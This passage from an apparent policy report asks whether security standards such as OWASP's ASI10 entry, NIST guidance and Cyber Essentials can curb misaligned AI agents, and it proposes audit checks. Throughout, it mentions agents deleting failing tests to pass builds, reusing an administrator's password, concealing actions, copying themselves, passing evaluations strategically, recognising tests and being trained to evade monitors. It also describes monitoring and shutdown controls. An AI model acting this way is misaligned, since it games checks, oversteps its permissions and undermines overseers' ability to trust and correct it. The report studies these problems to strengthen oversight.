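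The most informative case is a small one, ConstantX, a test suite for agents that maps its tests to OWASP's entries. For ASI10 it tests whether an agent can be started or steered through unauthorised channels, such as injected code or automated triggers. It openly excludes behavioural drift, reward hacking and self-replication, on the grounds that they show up only over long periods of use and so cannot be tested in a sandbox. It also excludes an agent that "strategically passes evaluation". ConstantX deserves credit for disclosing these limits, but a buyer who sees only a pass mark beside ASI10 would assume that the agent had been tested for misalignment, when the tests leave out nearly everything an alignment researcher would look for.

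Official vocabulary instead uses the term "uninstructed" actions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), an academic taxonomy that predates the OWASP list, has a similar order of priorities. It divides threats to agents into five categories, starting with prompt injection and ending with "governance and autonomy concerns". It also covers failures without an adversary, such as when a badly worded request or a long conversation changes an agent's behaviour, but calls them "unintentional" prompt injection. This is an unusual kind of dilution, because the taxonomy includes the failure but names it as an attack.

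### Tenth out of ten

Auth0, which sells login and identity services, tells developers that the OWASP list runs "from most critical to least". Many readers will take the order that way, whether or not OWASP meant it so strictly. A security team that has time for three projects this year will start with the first three entries: hijacked goals, misused tools and stolen privileges. It may not reach ASI10, the last entry, before the next edition is out. Anyone shortening a procurement questionnaire will probably cut from the bottom of the list too.

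The low rank matters less than it seems to, because parts of misalignment also fall under higher entries. In TechRepublic's summary, ASI02 includes the misuse of legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, and ASI03 includes agents that unintentionally reuse or escalate credentials, neither of which requires an attacker. The software company could file the administrator's password under ASI03 and, on a loose reading, the deleted tests under ASI02. That leaves concealment, self-copying and hidden aims for the tenth entry. These worry alignment researchers most, and security teams have the fewest tools to deal with them.

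Supporters reply that any entry gives later work something to refer to. For example, *OWASP ASI10 Rogue Agents*, by the security firm Zealynx, tells readers that "rogue" means "misaligned in production", and explains that an agent rewarded for speed may skip verification and one rewarded for finishing may hide its uncertainty. It argues that the problem belongs in a security standard as well as in AI safety research. Zealynx has services to sell, but its readers may never have met the idea elsewhere. Even ConstantX's admission depends on the entry, because without ASI10 the suite would have had no gap to declare.

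So far, vendors have used this hook more than alignment researchers have. OWASP also launched an adoption challenge, which offers recognition and certification to organisations that apply the list, and a research partnership with the British laboratory LASR to turn findings into controls. The certification could reward companies for tests as partial as ConstantX's, but the partnership could help to produce better ones, and an alignment group that already tests models for scheming could contribute to it.

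The definition itself would be easy to fix. An advocate could ask OWASP to extend it beyond "malicious or compromised" agents to agents that nobody has attacked, and to require anyone who claims to have tested for ASI10 to say whether the tests covered such agents. OWASP chooses its entries based on incidents, so the events of 2026, from the fitness class to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, would give this proposal more support than it could have had in 2025.

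## Whether adopted security standards change what organisations do

An entry in OWASP's list or a definition in NIST guidance has no effect until somebody requires a company to act on it and the company responds by changing how it builds or supervises its agents. Supporters of the security route expect both steps to happen, while sceptics expect companies to do only the paperwork. Governments and industries have used security standards for ordinary computer systems long enough to partly test these expectations.

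### How a voluntary standard becomes expected

Wallsten and Oh Lam wrote in June 2026 that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect courts, federal buyers and insurers to adopt whatever NIST publishes on agents, leaving firms little practical choice but to conform. They gave no data, but there is precedent for all three groups doing this.

Purchasing rules change what organisations do fastest, because a buyer can turn a voluntary standard into a contract term. The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment on five technical controls (firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and prompt updates), which an outside body reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors also test a sample of the organisation's systems.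 Some central government contracts require a certificate, notably where the supplier handles personal information.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), a study for the British government, found that 35% of surveyed users named government contracts as their main reason for first getting a certificate. Users also reported that a third of the contracts they had entered into over the past year required one. The number of certificates issued each month rose from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024.

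Negligence claims work more slowly. A customer who sues has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a judge who has never dealt with an AI agent will want an outside measure of what careful companies do. If the software company's customers sued over incorrect refunds, their lawyers could ask why it had ignored official advice on supervising agents. Choi (2025) reports in *NIST's Software UnStandards* that legal commentators have proposed NIST's standards as a simple way to satisfy the duty of reasonable care, and describes this as hope for a "quick-fix solution".

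Legislators can settle in advance much of what a company would otherwise have to argue in court about its security. A 2018 Ohio law, for example, shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have implemented appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

Insurers and financial regulators can add to the pressure. Cyber Essentials offers eligible organisations liability insurance at no extra cost. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told clients that NIST's non-binding frameworks often influence what supervisors expect of banks and other regulated firms, and that NIST's work on agents might do the same. The Ohio law and the British contracts suggest that Pillsbury is broadly right, though law firms have a commercial reason to make voluntary documents sound important.

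### How far NIST's Cybersecurity Framework spread

The Cybersecurity Framework is a good test of the argument because NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and health care. An executive order in early 2013 led to the framework, which NIST issued a year later, according to Insurance Journal's *Most Critical Infrastructure Sectors Haven’t Adopted NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2022). Ohio gave the framework legal value four years after its release.

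Agencies took much longer to find out who used the framework. Federal Times' *Agencies fail to adequately measure critical infrastructure adoption of NIST cyber framework* (2018) reported on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. Most sectors had taken some action to adopt the framework, but none of the agencies responsible for them had measured whether individual organisations used it. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that two of the nine lead agencies had developed methods to measure this. In 2022 GAO found that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three of 16 sectors, taken initial steps to do so in four, and done nothing in the other nine.

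The agencies couldn't compel operators to answer. They could get information only through surveys and sharing arrangements with industry groups, according to Defense One's *Agencies Must Measure Cybersecurity Improvements, Report Says* (2022). Health officials told GAO that the pandemic and a rise in ransomware had drawn resources away from this work. GAO found that the agencies mostly didn't know whether their sectors had adopted the framework, although Insurance Journal's headline was that most had not.

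GAO did find some signs of benefit. All 12 organisations in its 2020 review were using the framework voluntarily and reported that it had helped them, but organisations usually speak well of something they chose to adopt. The best figure comes from the Environmental Protection Agency, which found a 32% increase in the use of recommended security controls at 146 water utilities, as GAO reported in 2022. This is a change in what the utilities did, not just in their paperwork, but they may have been tightening their security anyway, and the figure doesn't show whether they had fewer break-ins.

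The framework's history supports Wallsten and Oh Lam on legal and commercial weight. It gives much less support to the claim that the framework made hospitals or power companies safer, because the government had hardly checked. Guidance on misaligned agents would start with the same lack of evidence, and officials would find it harder to count actions that agents took without instructions than to count installed controls.

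### Flaws that survive perfect compliance

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed a security standard exactly. It covered three American standards that are enforced: the tax authority's rules for protecting federal tax information, the payment card industry's data security standard, and a standard for securing the computers that run the electric grid. Breaking such rules can bring heavy fines, and one energy company had recently been fined $10 million. Another organisation, which helped with the study, had 10% of its workforce working only on compliance.

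Six researchers, each working alone, read the tax standard line by line and logged every phrase that could leave a compliant organisation insecure. They kept only the issues they all agreed on. Smaller groups then did the same with the other two standards. Across the three standards they found 148 issues, which they traced to four root causes: requirements that would directly expose data, controls that nobody could enforce as written, processes with missing steps, and ambiguous wording.

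The researchers then asked four outside experts, among them a co-author of the electric grid framework and a member of the payment card standards council, to judge 49 of the issues. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. The researchers had favoured the most serious issues when they picked the 49, so the experts may not have confirmed the same share of the rest. On the other hand, all four experts worked in compliance and had some reason to defend the standards.

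NIST has insisted that organisations should not use compliance programmes as audit checklists, but all four experts had seen auditors go through the documents line by line. Stevens and colleagues also cite evidence that many organisations do the required work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. Some have rearranged their networks so that fewer systems fall within the auditor's scope. Researchers on management standards call such gaps between certificate and practice "decoupling". The best-known example is the American retailer Target, which auditors certified as compliant with the card standard in September 2013, two months before it suffered a massive data breach.

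Neither a breach at one certified company nor the 2020 study can show that certification is useless. The study assumed full compliance and looked for the problems that remained, so it did not measure how much worse security would have been without the standard. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) reports that organisations under compliance mandates add their own security measures to fill gaps they see in the rules. A gap in a standard therefore does least damage at organisations that already care about the problem. A clause on misalignment would be most valuable at companies that don't care about it, and those are the companies most likely to do only what the auditor checks.

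Alignment researchers could apply the same method to draft standards, asking of each clause how a company could comply while its agent kept deleting failing tests. They would find at least one ambiguous specification in the October 2026 guidance, which lets each organisation decide which uninstructed actions are "significant". They should do this before publication, because Stevens and colleagues found no clear process for reporting flaws in a finished standard, though they did get one change made to the payment card standard.

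### What Cyber Essentials changed

The British government has tried harder than most to find out whether a security standard works. Between October and December 2023, Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a Cyber Essentials certificate and 516 that never had. It then interviewed 33 organisations from the first group.

Some of the results suggest that Cyber Essentials changes what organisations do. Among users, 76% said they had taken security measures beyond the five controls, and 71% said the scheme had made their organisation take security more seriously. One large company discovered through the scheme that 500 to 600 of its machines were near the end of their supported life, and said nobody would otherwise have been watching them.

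But users said they would probably have put the controls in place anyway. Their average answers for the five controls ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Pye Tait Consulting warns that organisations may overrate their good intentions, and that firms which seek a certificate may already have been more careful. Organisations that had never held a certificate reported similarly high understanding of security and confidence in it. The evaluators put this down to overconfidence, which is plausible because certified organisations had found weaknesses they hadn't known about. A sceptic could equally take it as a sign that the certificate makes little difference.

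There is better evidence for the controls than for the certificate. The evaluation cites research by Such and colleagues, who examined 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet and judged that the controls would mitigate 99% of them. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully mitigated 69% of 137 weaknesses and partly mitigated another 29%. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of many security measures and found that managing the systems that outsiders can reach and installing updates quickly were consistently the two most effective. Cyber Essentials partly covers both through its requirements on firewalls and updates. Woods and Seymour also noted that no authority collects such evidence and ranks controls by it, so the drafters of most standards have had to choose controls without a ranking.

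A certificate from a broader standard did not guarantee that an organisation met the five Cyber Essentials controls. ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is largely about how an organisation identifies and handles its risks. Of the 53 organisations in the survey that held an ISO 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but respondents had little reason to understate their security.

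The evaluation quotes a British government estimate, from 2022 data, that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 80% fewer insurance claims than organisations with the same policy and no certificate. By October 2024 the figure was 92%, which the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited in a speech the government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. She said the government had always believed that the scheme improved security, and "we can now prove that it does".

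A lower rate of insurance claims among certified firms doesn't prove that certification works, because even a large gap could come entirely from the kind of firm that seeks a certificate. In an invented example where certification has no effect, careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 10%, and 90% of certified firms are careful, compared with 20% of the others. Certified firms would then make claims in 1.9% of years and the others in 8.2%, so certified firms would make 77% fewer claims. Comparing firms with the same insurance policy helps only a little, since two firms can buy identical cover and look after their computers very differently.

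Clark also said that organisations which require their suppliers to hold certificates "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The evaluation published that day only weakly supports this. It found that 8% of users had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risk from suppliers, and 57% found it too difficult to tell.

Low take-up limits any effect that Cyber Essentials has. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, thought some results were promising but that such low take-up made it hard to judge value for money (RUSI's *Trickle-down cyber economics* (2024)). In the year to June 2025, the UK government counted 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 at the Plus level. About 31%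 of large firms held a certificate in the 2022–23 data, compared with 0.2% of firms with fewer than ten staff. After ten years, a cheap and well-publicised standard that some government contracts required had reached under 1% of its intended users. A voluntary clause about misaligned agents that no buyer required would probably do worse.

### Separating the standard from the firm

These comparisons can also be biased in the opposite direction. A bank attracts more attacks than a bakery and spends more on security, so a naive comparison could suggest that security spending causes break-ins. Woods and Böhme's *SoK*, a review of research on measuring cyber risk, shows that simple statistical relationships can produce spurious results like this and proposes a causal model for estimating how well security measures work.

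Pye Tait Consulting considered comparing users with non-users, surveying the same organisations before and at least a year after certification, or estimating from existing statistics what would have happened without the scheme. It chose the first because it was quicker and the scheme was already many years old. The evaluators matched the two groups only on size and location, and certification bodies sent the survey link to their own clients, so the sample of users wasn't random.

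One stronger design would follow the same firms over time alongside similar firms that never certify, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as a cautious management. The results would still mislead if firms tend to seek a certificate just after hiring a good security chief. A purchasing rule that applies only above some threshold allows a better comparison, because firms just above and just below the threshold should resemble each other. The strongest design would be for a government to offer free help with certification to firms it picks at random, then compare all the firms that received the offer, including those that turned it down, with those that didn't. Neither the GAO audits nor the British evaluation used any of these designs.

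Choosing which outcome to measure is just as difficult. Pye Tait Consulting did not count cyber attacks, because successful attacks may be rare and organisations are reluctant to disclose them. With AI agents, a company that adopts the October guidance on monitoring will probably record more uninstructed actions in its first year because it has started looking for them. A study based on companies' own incident counts could then wrongly find that the guidance made agents worse. Researchers could avoid this by giving agents at adopting and non-adopting companies the same tasks, including some that tempt the agent to misbehave, for example with a failing test or a password left in a file. They would count how often the agents misbehave and how often each company's own monitoring detects it.

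That study is feasible for ordinary companies that deploy agents, because there are thousands of them, but too few companies train the most capable models to give a reliable statistical result. Evidence about those developers would have to come from their records, such as evidence of whether one changed a training run or delayed a release because of a standard's requirements.

### What agent developers disclose

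*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of current practice. It covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers recorded 45 items of information about each agent from public sources, then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Eight of the items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries.

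| What the researchers looked for | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No safety framework documented | 10 |
| No compliance standards documented | 5 |
| Safety documentation specific to the agent, not just its model | 4 |

Evidence of compliance with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 was much easier to find than safety results. These standards mostly cover how a company protects data and runs its operations, and business buyers routinely ask for them. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building sales and customer service agents, has several compliance certifications and has undergone an outside penetration test, but HubSpot didn't publish the test's method or results. Once a customer has set up automatic triggers, Breeze agents can act without anyone's approval, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented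 way to stop them.

This gives supporters of standards some encouragement, since it suggests that developers obtain and publish what their customers demand. It also supports the sceptics, because a customer who reads the certificates learns almost nothing about how the agent behaves when nobody has attacked it. Staufer and colleagues describe the pattern as a weaker form of safetywashing. Large developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the most thorough safety reports, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was the only product with information on all eight safety items. The frameworks that the researchers credit include companies' own policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which did not come out of a security standard.

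The Index measures only what developers disclose, and a developer may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing. Only 23% of the companies replied at all, and four sent substantive comments. The researchers finished collecting data only three weeks after OWASP released its list and before NIST's consultation on agents opened, so their results cannot show whether either had an effect, but they do provide a baseline. If a later edition finds that many of the 135 gaps have closed, and that they closed faster for the practices NIST recommended than for others, that would be some of the first evidence that the guidance had changed anything.

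### What an inspector could check

Cyber Essentials can work as a checklist because assessors can check its controls directly. They can see whether a laptop has the latest updates, and research connects updating promptly with fewer break-ins. But no accepted test shows that a model is aligned, and, as Mallah warned, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Companies that tidy up before an audit present a similar problem, but an auditor can catch them by arriving unannounced. An unannounced test doesn't help if the model recognises it from its content. The evaluator would have to make the test indistinguishable from real work, or study records of real work instead.

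Evidence from security suggests that a requirement is more likely to change what companies do if an inspector can see whether they have met it and if meeting it is known to reduce harm. The table assesses whether an inspector could see compliance with requirements that bear on misalignment. Most of these requirements come from the proposals and guidance described in earlier sections, and the assessments are inferences from how each requirement would work.

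| Requirement | How an inspector could check it | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's permissions with controls outside the model | Attempt forbidden actions with the agent's own credentials | Harm through permitted actions |
| Keep logs that the agent cannot alter | Pick past tasks at random and reconstruct them | Whether anyone reads the logs |
| Be able to stop the agent | Hold an unannounced drill, and check that its credentials and any copies stop working too | Whether an agent that resisted would stop |
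| Notice uninstructed actions | Plant known cases, then count detections and false alarms | Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant |
| Avoid training a model to evade its monitor | Search training records for penalties tied to the monitor's alerts | Whether the model learned concealment in another way |
| Record control incidents | Compare the incident register with the logs | Disputes over what is "significant" |
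| Test for misaligned aims | Read which tests the company ran and what they found | Whether the model has such aims |
| Ensure that the agent is aligned | No method | Everything |

A trained auditor could check the first four. On permissions, Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's provider has to enforce limits on its privileges outside the generative model, because the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be secure. Shutdown is an easy place to begin, since Staufer and colleagues found four agents that act autonomously and have no documented way to stop them. A drill would at least show whether an agent can be stopped.

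Planted cases would help the software company most. An auditor could give its agent a copy of the refund code with the fault still in it and ask for a passing build. If the agent deletes the tests and nobody at the company notices, the company fails, regardless of its policies. Scoring the company on the measures Gekker and colleagues propose for monitors (speed, false alarms and coverage) would let buyers compare vendors. A company could prepare for the planted cases it expects, as firms prepare for audits, so the auditor would have to keep changing them.

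The training requirement matters most for the leading developers, and is unusual because it concerns how training shapes a model's behaviour. An inspector would need training records, which companies guard closely. The European Commission might be able to demand these records from providers, but an American auditor working from voluntary guidance could only request them.

Checklist compliance is most likely when a standard requires companies to test for misaligned aims. A company can meet this requirement with a narrow test, as ConstantX's partial coverage of OWASP's entry on rogue agents showed. Drafters could reduce the damage by making the company publish the version it tested, the tools and permissions the agent had, the behaviours it left out, and any signs that the model had recognised the test. An inspector could then verify that the published account was accurate, though not that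 the agent was safe. Even this would be a considerable change for the 25 agents in the Index that have no published internal safety results.

The value of a bare duty to ensure alignment depends on what happens to a company that cannot prove it has complied. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. A regulator enforcing a binding law can keep such an agent off the market for that reason. Nobody has that power under voluntary guidance, and a company that wants a contract will simply state that its agent is aligned.
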